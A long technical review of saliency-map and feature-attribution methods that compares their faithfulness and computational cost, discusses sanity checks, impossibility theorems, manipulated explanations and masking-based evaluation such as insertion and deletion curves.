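Zheng, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Information Bottleneck Learning for Faithful Time Series Forecasting Explanations*, timed several methods on a graphics card and converted the times to forward-equivalents. The model they explained used 96 hours of seven-channel data from an electricity transformer to forecast the next 96 hours. A plain gradient took about 2.5 forward-equivalents. Occlusion, which masks one block of the input at a time, took 46. Integrated Gradients took 91 with 32 steps, and TIMING, a version of it that keeps random stretches of the series at their real values, took 148 with 50 steps. These two methods took 2.8 and 3.0 forward-equivalents per step, so three per step is a fair rule of thumb.

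They also measured faithfulness on this dataset (ETTh1) and two others. The score is comprehensiveness minus sufficiency, both measured as shifts in the forecast, so higher is better. Every method had to pick the same number of inputs, about 14 to 20 percent of the total depending on the dataset.

| Method | Forward-equivalents on ETTh1 | Score on ETTh1 | Score on ETTm1 | Score on Weather |
|---|---|---|---|---|
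| Occlusion | 46 | 0.820 | 0.637 | 0.703 |
| Integrated Gradients | 91 | 0.567 | 0.547 | 0.768 |
| TIMING | 148 | 0.660 | 0.555 | 0.771 |
| Dynamask | About 1,500 (500 steps at three each) | 0.310 | 0.216 | 0.389 |
| ExtremalMask | About 1,500 (500 steps at three each) | 0.292 | 0.148 | 0.260 |

On ETTh1, occlusion was the most faithful of these methods and took about half the computation of Integrated Gradients. Dynamask and ExtremalMask, which use 500 gradient passes to adjust a mask until the selected inputs preserve the forecast, were far less faithful than either. On Weather, Integrated Gradients was more faithful than occlusion. Weather has 21 channels, so occlusion needs 168 forward passes there, up from 56 on ETTh1, while the 32 steps of Integrated Gradients still take the equivalent of only about 96. On all three datasets, whichever of the two needed less computation was also more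 faithful.

The comparison favours occlusion in some ways. The model contains gates that switch blocks of input fully on or off, and gradients cannot pass through them. Zheng and colleagues therefore ran the gradient methods and the mask optimizers on a softened version of the model, but ran occlusion on the real one. Occlusion also used blocks of the same length as the model's, and it works much like the test, since both replace inputs and measure how the forecast changes.

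Zheng and colleagues were promoting their own forecaster, IB-Forecast, which selects a small set of inputs and produces its explanation as part of the forward pass. Its built-in mask scored 0.950 on ETTh1 with no extra computation. The other methods in the table were also explaining IB-Forecast, which had learned to use few inputs. DLinear, a linear forecaster whose weights give an exact explanation, scored only 0.387 on ETTh1 when judged on its own forecasts. It relies on the whole input window, so no small set of inputs could reproduce its forecast. The score therefore depends on how much a model concentrates on a few inputs, as well as on whether the explanation is true.

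A second experiment avoided masking in the evaluation. The researchers generated artificial series with known short events that determined the future, and checked how well each method ranked those events above the rest of the series. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the plain gradient scored 0.846 for simple pulses and Integrated Gradients 0.839. With a misleading copy of the pulse added, they scored 0.769 and 0.775, and for slow trends 0.602 and 0.637. Integrated Gradients used 32 times as many gradient passes, but this made little difference except on trends. Occlusion scored higher than both in every case. The test's weakness is that it compares maps with what caused the data, and a model may have learned to rely on something else.

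The methods rank differently on image classifiers. In *Saliency strikes back*, Muzellec, Fel and colleagues (2023) timed methods as they explained the outputs of ResNet50, a standard classifier, for 100 photographs. They scored each map by adding pixels to a blank baseline in order of importance, removing them from the full image in the same order, and subtracting the second result from the first.

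- The plain gradient took 0.78 seconds and scored 0.18.
- Grad-CAM took 5.24 seconds and scored 0.31.
- VarGrad, which measures how much gradients vary across noisy copies, took 41.5 seconds and scored 0.36.
- Occlusion took 368 seconds and scored 0.17.
- Sobol, a black-box method that masks many random combinations of regions, took 578 seconds and scored 0.34.

Occlusion came last here, though it was the best choice on ETTh1. Grad-CAM took almost seven times as long as the plain gradient despite its shorter backward pass, so the number of passes is only a rough guide to running time. Neither study supports a fixed ranking of methods, and both show that a method that takes more computation can be less faithful, even on the same model and with the same test.

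### Cleaning up noisy maps

Researchers disagree about whether the speckle in raw gradient maps reflects how the model works. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* still called the question open in 2025. Removing the speckle makes a map more faithful only if the speckle is misleading.

Muzellec and colleagues used the Fourier transform to separate saliency maps into coarse and fine patterns, and found that gradient maps contain far more fine detail than maps from black-box methods. Much of this detail comes from max-pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small patch. In the backward pass, the entire derivative goes to that value's position and its neighbours get nothing, which produces a checkerboard. An untrained network showed a similar pattern, so it need not reflect anything the network has learned. A gradient without its fine detail predicted the model's response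 to small changes almost as well as the full gradient did.

Their remedy, FORGrad, removes all detail finer than a cut-off. They choose the cut-off separately for each network and method by trying many values on 1,280 images and keeping the one with the best faithfulness score. On another 1,280 images, the plain gradient's score rose from 0.18 to 0.27 and SmoothGrad's from 0.23 to 0.37, while VarGrad's fell from 0.36 to 0.35. The filtering added almost no computing time.

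These gains are some evidence of greater faithfulness, but FORGrad was tuned on the same score that went up. A second score, which checks whether the importance of random sets of pixels predicts how much removing them hurts the model's prediction, barely changed (0.40 to 0.39 for the plain gradient). Muzellec and colleagues argue that this score is biased, because random maps do better on it when they contain more fine detail. They may be right, but the first score could have the opposite bias, because removing pixels in the order a blurred map ranks them takes out whole patches at once, which may damage an image more than removing scattered pixels.

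Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025), in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, take the other side. They argue that speckled gradients reflect sharp changes in the function the network computes, and that ReLU units help to cause these changes. On this view, smoothing replaces the network f with a surrogate f̃, a smoother function that nobody is using. SmoothGrad is the clearest case, because its map approximates the exact gradient of a model that averages its outputs over noisy copies of the input. They define the explanation gap as the total squared difference between the two gradients over the data:

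- G(f, f̃) = ∫ ‖∇f(x) − ∇f̃(x)‖² dx

For most methods the surrogate is implicit, so the gap is estimated from how much the method changes the average fineness of the map. For a small ReLU network trained on ten classes of photographs, the estimated gap was 0.104 for SmoothGrad, 0.097 for Grad-CAM and 0.007 for Integrated Gradients. The gap depends heavily on the network. SmoothGrad's was 0.017 on ResNet50 and 0.001 on a vision transformer, a newer design whose gradients SmoothGrad hardly changed.

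The plain gradient has a gap of zero by definition, which makes it faithful only to the model's response to tiny changes. The estimate is crude because it compares how speckled the maps are, so a map that highlighted the wrong region but was as speckled as the gradient would also have a gap of zero. The measure is useful as a warning that a clean map may describe a smoothed model, but not as evidence that the raw map is better for finding, say, a watermark.

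Changing the network itself is another way to get cleaner maps. Mehrpanah and colleagues trained networks with a smooth version of ReLU and got plain gradients with about half the average fineness, again with a gap of zero. In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026) trained networks on images altered to mislead them, a method called adversarial training, and blurred the feature maps of an early layer. Then 65 graduate students with experience in computer vision rated plain gradient maps on a scale from 1 to 5. Average agreement that the map gave enough information to understand the decision rose from 2.08 for normally trained networks to 3.33, and agreement with "I trust the model's classification" rose from 2.02 to 3.14.

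The maps clearly became easier to read. To test faithfulness, Bhusal and colleagues removed the highest-scoring pixels and measured how much accuracy fell. The plain gradient's score improved from 0.13 to 0.19 on ImageNette, a set of ordinary photographs, but only from 0.22 to 0.23 on small pictures of clothing. Integrated Gradients improved on two datasets but got worse on the clothing pictures, from 0.32 to 0.28. Each score also comes from a different network, so an increase may mean that the new network relies on fewer pixels, not that the map describes it better.

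Retraining lowered accuracy from 96.3 to 66.6 percent on ImageNette and by about ten points on each of the two datasets that the students saw. The students, who saw neither these figures nor which network had produced each map, trusted the less accurate networks more. For someone debugging a model already in use, the retrained network is a different model, and its clean maps may not show the original's bugs.

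## How a map can miss the evidence, and quick checks for it

A saliency map can follow its formula exactly and still leave out what a developer needs to know. Suppose x₁ is 1 if a photograph shows a horse, x₂ is 1 if it carries a copyright tag, and two small models each output a score for "horse":

- OR: f = min(1, x₁ + x₂)
- AND: f = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1)

The OR model, which is the capped sum from the earlier toy examples, outputs 1 if either input is 1. The AND model outputs 1 only if both inputs are 1. The photograph has a horse and a tag, so its input is (1, 1), and the baseline (0, 0) has neither. Both models output 1 for the photograph and 0 for the baseline.

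### Two models with the same map

OR again has a gradient of (0, 0) and Integrated Gradients scores of (0.5, 0.5). AND is still rising at (1, 1), so its gradient there is (1, 1). AND rises only on the second half of the path from the baseline, where the inputs sum to more than 1, so its Integrated Gradients scores are also (0.5, 0.5).

SHAP produces the same map by adding the inputs in both possible orders and averaging how much each one changes the output. The first input added raises the output by 1 in OR and by nothing in AND, while the second raises it by nothing in OR and by 1 in AND, so each input again averages 0.5. Any method must give this result if its scores add up to the output's difference from the baseline and it treats interchangeable inputs alike.

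| | OR | AND |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient at (1, 1) | (0, 0) | (1, 1) |
| Integrated Gradients from (0, 0) | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) |
| Drop in output when one input is set to 0 | 0 for either | 1 for either |
| Output when only one input is kept | 1 | 0 |
| Minimal sufficient sets | x₁ alone; x₂ alone | x₁ and x₂ together |

When two inputs are both present and the model needs both (AND), occluding either one changes the output, so single-feature occlusion shows that each matters. If either input is enough (OR), occluding one changes nothing because the other is still there, and both get a score of zero. A developer who greys out the tag in a horse photo and sees no change may therefore conclude that the model ignores tags, although adding a tag to a photo of a sports car would make the model call it a horse. Testing each input with the others removed reveals this and takes one more forward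 pass per input.

Both tests can fail when the evidence involves more regions. If a model needs any two of three regions, removing one doesn't change the output and keeping only one gives an output of zero, so neither test identifies any of the three.

### The impossibility theorem

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove a general result of this kind. It covers every attribution method with two properties:

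- A method is complete if its scores add up to f(x) minus the model's average output over the baseline.
- A method is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of separate functions of single features, each feature gets the score it would get if its own function were the whole model.

"Linear" describes the method here, and the model can be a deep network. Integrated Gradients and SHAP are both complete and linear.

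The theorem treats reading a map as a statistical test. A user wants to know whether the output changes when one feature moves by up to δ from its current value. The null hypothesis is that the output stays constant, and the alternative is that it changes by at least ε. The user looks at the scores and rejects the null hypothesis with some probability. Specificity is the probability of not rejecting the null hypothesis when it is true, and sensitivity is the probability of rejecting it when the alternative is true. Both are worst-case values over all the models the user might be facing.

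Someone who ignores the map and rejects with probability r has a specificity of 1 − r and a sensitivity of r, which add up to 1. For any complete and linear method, and any way of reading its scores, Bilodeau and colleagues prove that

- specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

So the scores are not guaranteed to be more accurate than guessing. This is also true when a user wants to know whether raising a feature would raise or lower the output.

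Two models with one feature each show why. Let the input be x = 1 and the baseline 0, so that completeness fixes the score at f(1) − f(0). Model A outputs 0 everywhere. Model B falls in a straight line from 0 at x = 0 to −2 at x = 0.8, then climbs steeply and passes through 0 at x = 1. Both get a score of 0, although between x = 0.9 and x = 1.1, A stays at 0 while B rises from −1 to 1. A user who rejects with probability r on seeing a score of 0 is right about A with probability 1 − r and about B with probability r.

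The full proof shows that for any behaviour near the input and any score, there is a model with both, because one can bend the function farther from the input to produce that score. The bend needs only two straight pieces, which ordinary ReLU networks can represent.

The theorem shows only that a guarantee is missing, so Integrated Gradients may still describe a particular trained network well. It assumes a rich class of models, so it does not apply if the user knows that the model is linear. It also assumes a baseline outside the range of changes the user is asking about. Completeness means that the attributions add up to the difference between the model's output and its output at the baseline, but the OR and AND models show that the way this total is split between features can still hide which features are sufficient.

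The theorem also doesn't cover methods that lack one of the two properties. The user can rely on the plain gradient to answer their question if the changes are small enough, but there is no guarantee for larger changes either.

Worst cases might be rare in practice, so Bilodeau and colleagues also looked at averages. For models of the form f(x) = axⁿ − x, with the coefficient a drawn from a normal distribution and a suitable baseline, the sign of the score at x = 1 disagrees with the sign of the slope between a quarter and half of the time. They then trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets, five tabular and three image. To see how the networks behaved, they varied one feature at a time in 20 test examples, by up to 10 percent of that feature's range.

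SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to chance in almost every case. On tabular data, the gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better. On images, every method performed close to chance, but each feature was a single pixel. People usually read a map by regions, so the image results are weak evidence of whether a bright patch over a watermark is informative.

Running the model directly does come with a guarantee. Assume that the output changes by at most L per unit of change in the feature. The user tries n random values within δ of the present one and concludes that the model is sensitive if any output changes by more than ε. This test never gives a false alarm, and its sensitivity is

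- 1 − (1 − 2ε / (Lδ))ⁿ

With L = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, five forward passes give a sensitivity of 92 percent. Integrated Gradients with 20 steps takes about as much compute as 60 forward passes and has no such guarantee. But the number of passes needed grows exponentially with the number of features. For ten features, such as ten pixels of a watermark, Bilodeau and colleagues put the number at roughly 20,000 for a sensitivity above 90 percent. A developer can avoid most of these passes by replacing the whole watermark at once, but then learns only about that replacement.

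### Suppressors and conspicuous features

A map can also describe the model accurately and still mislead a developer about the data. Let y be the label and n be noise, such as lighting, and suppose the model receives x₁ = y + n and x₂ = n. The best model is f = x₁ − x₂, which equals y exactly. Its gradient is (1, −1), so the two inputs look equally important. But x₂ is unrelated to the label and only helps the model cancel the noise in x₁. Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor.

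The map is faithful because the model does rely on x₂. A developer who mistook x₂ for a shortcut and removed it would leave the model with the noise. *Feature salience* draws on work since 2014 by Stefan Haufe, Rick Wilming and others, which shows that popular attribution methods systematically give importance to suppressors. Wilming and colleagues hold that a feature should count as important only if it is statistically associated with the label. That requirement is reasonable for someone looking for shortcuts, but a map made from the model alone cannot meet it. A developer can check in the data whether the feature on its own predicts the label, without running the model.

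A translucent watermark over an animal in an image could be a suppressor if the network subtracts it from the animal. *Feature salience* tested how maps treat watermarks by training networks to tell cats from dogs on three versions of 9,600 photographs. In one version, 80 percent of dogs and 20 percent of cats had a watermark. In another, half of each had one, so the watermark was uncorrelated with the label. In the third, no image had one.

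The networks trained on the first version did use the shortcut. On similar images, they ranked a random dog above a random cat 92 percent of the time. When the watermark was equally common on cats and dogs, the figure fell to 79 percent.

The maps hardly reflected whether the watermark had been informative in training. With five attribution methods, the watermark's area received about twice the average importance when the watermark was present and about the average when it was absent, for all the networks. The presence of the watermark accounted for 45 to 67 percent of the variation in importance across the networks, while whether it had been informative in training accounted for only 2 to 3 percent. An edge filter, which doesn't use a network, also highlighted the watermark.

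Part of the cause seems to be the pixel values. The researchers reversed the colour encoding so that dark pixels had high values, which left the pictures and the networks' accuracy essentially the same. Two of the five methods, a version of LRP and a gradient-based version of SHAP, then gave the area *less* importance when the watermark was there.

A bright watermark in a map is therefore poor evidence of a shortcut. The experiment gives weaker support for the claim that the maps were unfaithful, because the networks may have responded to the watermark. For networks trained without watermarks, the share of correct rankings fell from 90 to 87 percent when half the images had one, so some of the importance the maps assigned to it may have been accurate. Networks trained with the uninformative watermark may have used it as a suppressor. The study also tested only one kind of network, with default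 settings for every method.

### Randomizing the weights or the labels

If a map looks much the same for a trained network and for one with random weights, it can't help anyone debug the trained one. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, turned this idea into a test:

1. Make a map of an image with the trained network.
2. Replace the weights of the top layer, the one nearest the output, with random numbers and make the map again for the same class.
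3. Randomize the next layer down as well, make another map, and continue until every layer is random.
4. Compare each map with the original, both by eye and with a measure of similarity.

For step 4, "Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" uses rank correlation, with and without the signs of the scores, and two measures of visual similarity. It randomizes Inception v3, a standard image classifier, in 17 stages. With plain gradients, this requires 18 maps per image, or about 54 forward-equivalents. A shorter version compares only the trained network with a fully random one and takes about six.

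The plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed. Guided Backpropagation failed, and so did Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies a Grad-CAM map by a Guided Backpropagation map. Guided Backpropagation is a version of the gradient that sets negative values to zero whenever the backward pass goes through a ReLU. Its maps are clean and attractive, but they did not change however much of the network was random.

Integrated Gradients and input times gradient produced maps of a bird in which the bird was still visible after several blocks of layers had been randomized. Both methods multiply by the input, and a picture multiplied by random numbers still looks like the picture. But the signs of the scores changed much earlier, and the signed rank correlation with the original maps fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random.

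In a second test, the developer shuffles the labels of the training images, trains the same kind of network until it has memorized them, and compares its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels. This takes a whole training run, so it is quick only for small models. Adebayo and colleagues ran the test on small images of digits and clothing, training until the network got more than 95 percent of the shuffled labels right. The gradient and SmoothGrad maps changed substantially. Guided Backpropagation still gave positive scores to most of a digit. Integrated Gradients still showed the digit's shape, and an analyst could easily have mistaken the map for a legitimate one.

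The paper also explains why a map can look sensible when the network has learned nothing. In a network with a single convolutional layer, the gradient at a pixel depends only on which nearby ReLU units are active. The pattern of active units is constant in uniform areas and changes at edges, so the map traces the outlines of objects even if the weights are random.

### The dispute over the test

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the result depends on the task. In an image of a white digit on black, the digit is the only thing to highlight, so the maps from a trained network and a random one may agree because both are right. They therefore designed tasks in which a trained network should rely on a different part of the image. In one, half the digits were missing their bottom half, and the network had to identify which. In another, each image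 combined two small photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one of them determined the label.

Guided Backpropagation passed on these tasks. With the paired photographs, its map of the trained network highlighted only the espresso, while its map of a random network highlighted both halves. The method therefore responds to the weights in some settings. The evidence is mostly example maps, but a few clear examples are enough to refute the claim that it never responds. Yona and Greenfeld also worry that the modified test may be too weak to distinguish between methods, since both the gradient and Guided Backpropagation pass it.

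A second objection is that the scoring favors noisy maps. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) prove in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* that a common similarity measure is close to its minimum when two maps are unrelated noise, so a method that returned random dots would get an excellent score. Raw gradients resemble noise, which may be one reason they do well.

Binder and colleagues also show that randomizing layers from the top preserves much of the network's behaviour, so a faithful map should stay partly the same. If the lower layers do not respond to a patch of grass, no random layer above them can respond to it either. Strong signals from the lower layers also tend to remain strong. They prove that if one group of signals is at least ten times as strong as another group with the same number of signals, the weaker group has at most about a 3 percent chance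 of contributing more to a unit with random weights. In ResNet-34, which has skip connections that copy signals past a layer, the class scores before and after randomizing a layer were clearly correlated.

They then ran a masking test on 1,000 photographs, replacing the 30 highest-scoring patches of each with blurred copies. Guided Backpropagation and several versions of LRP lowered the class score much more than the gradient, input times gradient and Integrated Gradients did. So a method that had failed the randomization test beat others that had done better on it.

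The two results are compatible. Most of these photographs show one main object, so a method that always outlines that object will find patches that matter to a working classifier. But it would outline the same object for a broken classifier, and a developer needs to tell the two classifiers apart. For debugging, failing the randomization test on one's own model is therefore the more serious fault.

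Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tried to repair the test in two ways. Their smooth version averages the maps of about 50 noisy copies of each image before comparing them, and randomizes from the bottom up. Gradient methods lost some of their advantage. The efficient version makes only two maps, one before and one after randomizing the whole network, and measures how much more disordered the second one is:

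- (H_random − H_trained) / H_trained

Here H is the entropy of the map's scores, which is higher when the scores are spread more evenly over their range. A faithful map's entropy should rise when the network becomes more disordered.

The efficient version ranked Guided Backpropagation above the gradient and SmoothGrad, reversing the original test's order. No method was best in every setting, and in some, LRP, Grad-CAM or SmoothGrad ranked slightly below a random map. Hedström and colleagues also rated the tests from 0 to 1 on whether their results stayed stable under minor disturbances and changed under major ones. The repaired versions usually did better than the original, but none of the three tests averaged more than 0.74 in any setting.

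The critics accept the original idea that a map should depend on the model. Binder and colleagues would use the test only as a yes-or-no check, and Hedström and colleagues found that every method they tried passes such a check, since all the maps changed to some degree. A sensible use is to run the short version on one's own model and typical images, keep the signs of the map values, and reject a method whose maps barely change. A pass is weak evidence, since a method can pass even if its maps do not flag the model's errors.

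### Changing the baseline, the seed or the method

Repeating a map with a different baseline takes as much compute as the first map and can reveal a lot. In the horse example, a baseline of (0, 1) represents a photograph with a tag but no horse. With this baseline, Integrated Gradients gives (0, 0) for OR and (1, 0) for AND, so the two models no longer have the same map. Only the horse differs between this baseline and the input, so the map shows whether the horse adds anything when the tag is already there.

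For photographs, a developer might compare black, white and blurred baselines. If a region is bright with only one of them, the finding depends on that baseline and needs a direct test. Bilodeau and colleagues compared two baselines for Integrated Gradients and found that setting every feature to zero was generally worse than setting every feature to its lowest value. They add that knowing the right baseline in advance requires knowing a lot about the data and the model.

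A seed is the number that starts a program's random choices. If a method that uses random samples, such as SmoothGrad or LIME, produces a map that changes with the seed, it needs more samples. Retraining the network with another seed is a separate check that takes much more computation. A shortcut that appears in the original network but not in the retrained one may come from chance in training, but the original network still has it.

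Comparing two methods is most useful when they fail in different ways. For OR, the gradient is blank and Integrated Gradients is not, which suggests the output has flattened near the input. Agreement between Integrated Gradients and input times gradient is weaker evidence because both multiply by the pixel values. An edge filter is also a useful comparison and needs no forward pass. If the map looks like the filter's output, the outlines may come from the photograph rather than anything the network learned. An edge can also be real evidence, so the next step is to change that part of the image and rerun the model.

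### Manipulated maps

None of these checks is designed to catch deliberate deception. *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame* (2019) shows that a small change to an image can turn its map into almost any chosen picture while the network's output stays practically the same. The attack worked on six attribution methods, four network designs and two datasets. *Seven Myths in Machine Learning Research* (2019) describes an earlier attack in which changes too small to see moved the bright areas of gradient and Integrated Gradients maps to irrelevant parts of the image without changing the predicted label.

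Inputs with the same output form a surface, and the gradient at each point is perpendicular to it. Where the surface bends sharply, a short step along it changes the gradient's direction a lot without changing the output. *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame* proves an upper limit on how much the map can change, and this limit grows with the curvature and the length of the step. Smoothing the explanation reduces the curvature and makes the map harder to manipulate, but the map then describes a smoothed version of the model.

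Recomputing the map on the same altered image won't expose the manipulation, because the gradient is still correct at that point. Computing it on slightly noisy copies may expose it, but a map that shifts between copies is not proof of tampering. Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2023), in *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust*, prove that no attribution method can always point to a change that would alter the decision and also stay stable under small changes to the input. For example, two almost identical loan applicants may need to change the same feature in opposite directions, so scores that point each applicant in the right direction must differ sharply.

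A map from someone with an interest in the result is therefore weak evidence. A company selling a diagnostic system could show maps that highlight the lungs while its network relies on the letters at the edge of the radiograph. It could do this without an attack, by choosing the images, method and baseline that give the best-looking maps. A buyer learns more by running the system on their own radiographs, with and without the letters.

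## Testing by masking whether the highlighted evidence is enough

Running a system with and without the letters on a radiograph tests one suspicion. A masking test checks a whole saliency map in much the same way:

1. Divide the input into regions, such as patches of similar colour in a photograph or words in a text.
2. Rank the regions by their average score in the map.
3. To test sufficiency, keep the top k regions and replace the rest with a baseline. To test necessity, replace the top k and keep the rest.
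4. Run the model and record its output for the class in question.

### Insertion and deletion curves

Any single value of k is arbitrary, so *RISE* (2018) proposed measuring the output over the whole ranking. The insertion curve starts from a blank image and shows how the output rises as the experimenter adds regions, most important first. The deletion curve starts from the full image and shows how the output falls as the experimenter removes regions in the same order. The area under each curve is roughly the average output across the steps, so a good map has a large insertion area and a small deletion area. *Black-box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps* (2020) extends the curves to object detectors by recording how closely each new detection matches the original.

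DeYoung and colleagues apply the same two tests to text in their ERASER scores. For methods that score every word, they average the drops in output over several values of k. They consider how to measure faithfulness an open research problem.

Take the dog photograph from the earlier example and divide it into head, body, grass and sky. The model gives "dog" a probability of 0.95 if it sees the head and the body, 0.90 for the head alone, 0.85 for the body alone and 0.05 for neither. Grass and sky have no effect. Averaging the output over zero to four regions gives these areas, with the ERASER scores for the top region alongside:

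| Ranking | Insertion (high is good) | Deletion (low is good) | ERASER sufficiency (low is good) | ERASER comprehensiveness (high is good) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head, body, grass, sky | 0.76 | 0.39 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Head, grass, sky, body | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Random (average of all orders) | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.49 | 0.04 |

The ranking that puts the body last scores almost as well on insertion as the best ranking, but worse than a random ranking on deletion, because the body keeps the output high until it is deleted at the end. A developer who looked only at deletion would reject this map even though its top-ranked region is enough to produce the label.

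The random ranking is a control, and it has the same area under the insertion and deletion curves. This is true of random rankings in general, because the regions left after random deletions are also a random set. So if a map's insertion area is no larger than its deletion area, its ranking did no better than chance on the two tests combined.

With 64 regions, computing both curves takes 128 forward passes. Here too, papers can differ on whether a high or low score is good. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026), for instance, removes the *least* important pixels first, so a high area under its deletion curve indicates a good map.

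### Searching for a sufficient set

A program can search for a sufficient set directly instead of testing regions that a map proposes. Greedy search tries every region alone on a blank image and keeps the one with the best score. It then tries adding each remaining region, keeps the best again, and continues until it has ranked them all. For 64 regions, this takes 64 + 63 + … + 1 = 2,080 evaluations. If the search scores necessity as well as sufficiency, each evaluation takes two forward passes, for a total of 4,160 passes.

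Greedy search is guaranteed to reach at least 63 percent of the best possible score, but only if returns diminish, meaning a region never adds more to a large set than to a smaller set inside it. *PhaseWin* proves that this guarantee does not apply to the usual score, which combines sufficiency and necessity. With that score, the values for a set and its complement always add up to the same total, so if returns diminished for sets, they would have to increase for their complements. Both can hold only if each region adds a fixed amount, whatever else is in the set. The reason to use greedy search is therefore that it works well in experiments.

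PhaseWin, published in June 2026, speeds up greedy search by not rescoring every region at every step. It works in phases:

1. Screening: measure how much each remaining region would add to the score, and accept the best one.
2. Pruning: compare the other gains with the best one. Put regions with similar gains on a shortlist, drop regions with tiny gains, and leave the rest for the next phase.
3. Window refinement: measure again only the most promising regions within a window of the shortlist, usually 16 regions wide. Accept or postpone each one, and end the phase when the gains become much smaller.

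The amount of computation grows linearly with the number of regions if the number of phases stays the same. The analysis assumes that the evidence falls into a few blocks, such as the head and the body, and that the first region from each block provides most of that block's gain.

TRACE, which Gu and colleagues introduced in July 2026, doesn't build a ranking at all. It looks for the best mask of a fixed size, by default eight regions out of 64 for classifiers:

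1. Give every region the same weight.
2. Draw 32 random masks that each keep exactly eight regions, favouring regions with higher weights.
3. Run the model on each masked image and select the seven masks with the highest outputs.
4. Raise the weights of regions that appear often in those seven masks, and lower the others.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until there have been five rounds, then return the best mask found.

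TRACE's search takes at most 160 forward passes, although there are about 4.4 billion possible masks. Gu and colleagues estimate the chance of finding a mask that scores at least 80 percent as high as the best one. If one mask in 200 is that good, 160 purely random draws would find one 55 percent of the time. If each round also multiplies the odds of drawing a good mask by 1.5, the chance rises to 88 percent. Both percentages depend on assumed numbers, so they are illustrations more than measurements. By default, TRACE scores only sufficiency, so the evidence a mask keeps may be enough for the prediction without being necessary for it.

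### What the extra forward passes buy

*PhaseWin* compares several methods on 5,000 photographs that CLIP ViT-L/14, a transformer trained to match images with captions, classified correctly. Each photograph had up to 50 regions. The paper counts forward passes only for the black-box methods, so the compute figures for the three gradient methods below are estimates based on the number of gradient passes they usually need. Grad-ECLIP is a gradient method designed for CLIP, and RISE averages thousands of random masks, weighting each by the model's output for it.

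| Method | Insertion | Deletion | Forward-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.440 | 0.478 | About 3 |
| Grad-ECLIP | 0.649 | 0.279 | About 3 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.421 | 0.501 | 60 to 900 |
| RISE | 0.636 | 0.316 | 5,000 |
| PhaseWin | 0.799 | 0.163 | 872 |
| Greedy search | 0.824 | 0.139 | 1,736 |

Grad-ECLIP did slightly better than RISE on both scores with less than a thousandth of the computation. The plain gradient and Integrated Gradients both had a larger deletion area than insertion area, so their rankings of regions were probably no better than random on this model. Both did better on ResNet-101, an older convolutional network, where Integrated Gradients (insertion 0.506, deletion 0.335) beat the plain gradient (insertion 0.465, deletion 0.364).

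PhaseWin came close to greedy search with half as many forward passes. It fell clearly behind on about 13 percent of the images, typically because a region's gain early in the search poorly predicted its later gain. Search had a larger advantage over the gradient methods on misclassified images when the target was the model's incorrect prediction. In that setting, PhaseWin's insertion score was 0.642, compared with 0.396 for Grad-ECLIP and 0.261 for the plain gradient.

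Gu and colleagues mostly use TRACE to give the other searches a better start. These are their results for ResNet-101, with 64 regions and correctly classified images:

| Method | Insertion | Deletion | Forward passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.466 | 0.375 | Not counted |
| RISE | 0.622 | 0.248 | 5,000 |
| PhaseWin | 0.804 | 0.148 | 1,750 |
| TRACE, then PhaseWin | 0.821 | 0.158 | 1,520 |
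| Greedy search | 0.841 | 0.130 | 4,080 |
| TRACE, then greedy search | 0.848 | 0.142 | 3,730 |

Starting with TRACE saved some computation and improved insertion a little, but made deletion slightly worse. In a smaller test on 100 images with CLIP, starting with TRACE raised greedy search's insertion score from 0.839 to 0.872, while starting from eight random regions lowered the score to about 0.826. So greedy search misses good combinations because it commits to one region at a time. Gu and colleagues also use TRACE masks to correct wrong answers by models that take images and text.

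### Inputs unlike the training data

A classifier trained on whole photographs has usually had no mostly grey images in its training data. Its output may change because the masked image differs from that data, even if the mask has hidden no evidence.

He, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Good-looking but Lacking Faithfulness*, measured how often masking produces unusual inputs. They ran a detector for such inputs on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The detector flagged 10 percent of the original test images, 64 percent after the researchers removed the most important tenth of each image, and 99.99 percent when they placed that tenth alone on a black background.

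The same researchers found that random removal often beat attribution methods. In one example, a model was certain that a piece of code contained a security flaw. Removing the 20 percent of words that the plain gradient ranked highest lowered its confidence to 28 percent, as did removing those that Integrated Gradients ranked highest. Removing 20 percent of the words at random lowered it to 12 percent. Random removal did better than most of the ten methods they tested on CIFAR-10 and a harder set of photographs, though the test worked well on handwritten digits.

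Random pixels may have an advantage because they disturb every part of the image. A fairer control would move a mask of the same shape to random positions, much as DeGrave and colleagues did when they swapped random patches between radiographs.

*Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) prefers deletion to insertion because deletion starts near the real image, while insertion starts from a blank one. Deletion still ends with a blank image, so this argument applies best to the first part of the curve. The paper also found that sharp maps tend to score better on deletion and spread-out maps on insertion, so the choice of score partly determines which method ranks highest.

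The choice of baseline also matters. Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) tested this in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* by computing the deletion area for several methods with four ways of removing a patch. Their model was a transformer that classifies breast MRI scans as malignant, benign or free of lesions. HiResCAM is a variant of Grad-CAM that does not average the gradients over positions.

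| How they removed a patch | Random | Grad-CAM | HiResCAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black, far below any real value | 0.355 | 0.347 | 0.358 |
| White, far above any real value | 0.409 | 0.332 | 0.383 |
| Darkest value in the scan | 0.476 | 0.323 | 0.388 |
| Attention masking | 0.512 | 0.336 | 0.417 |

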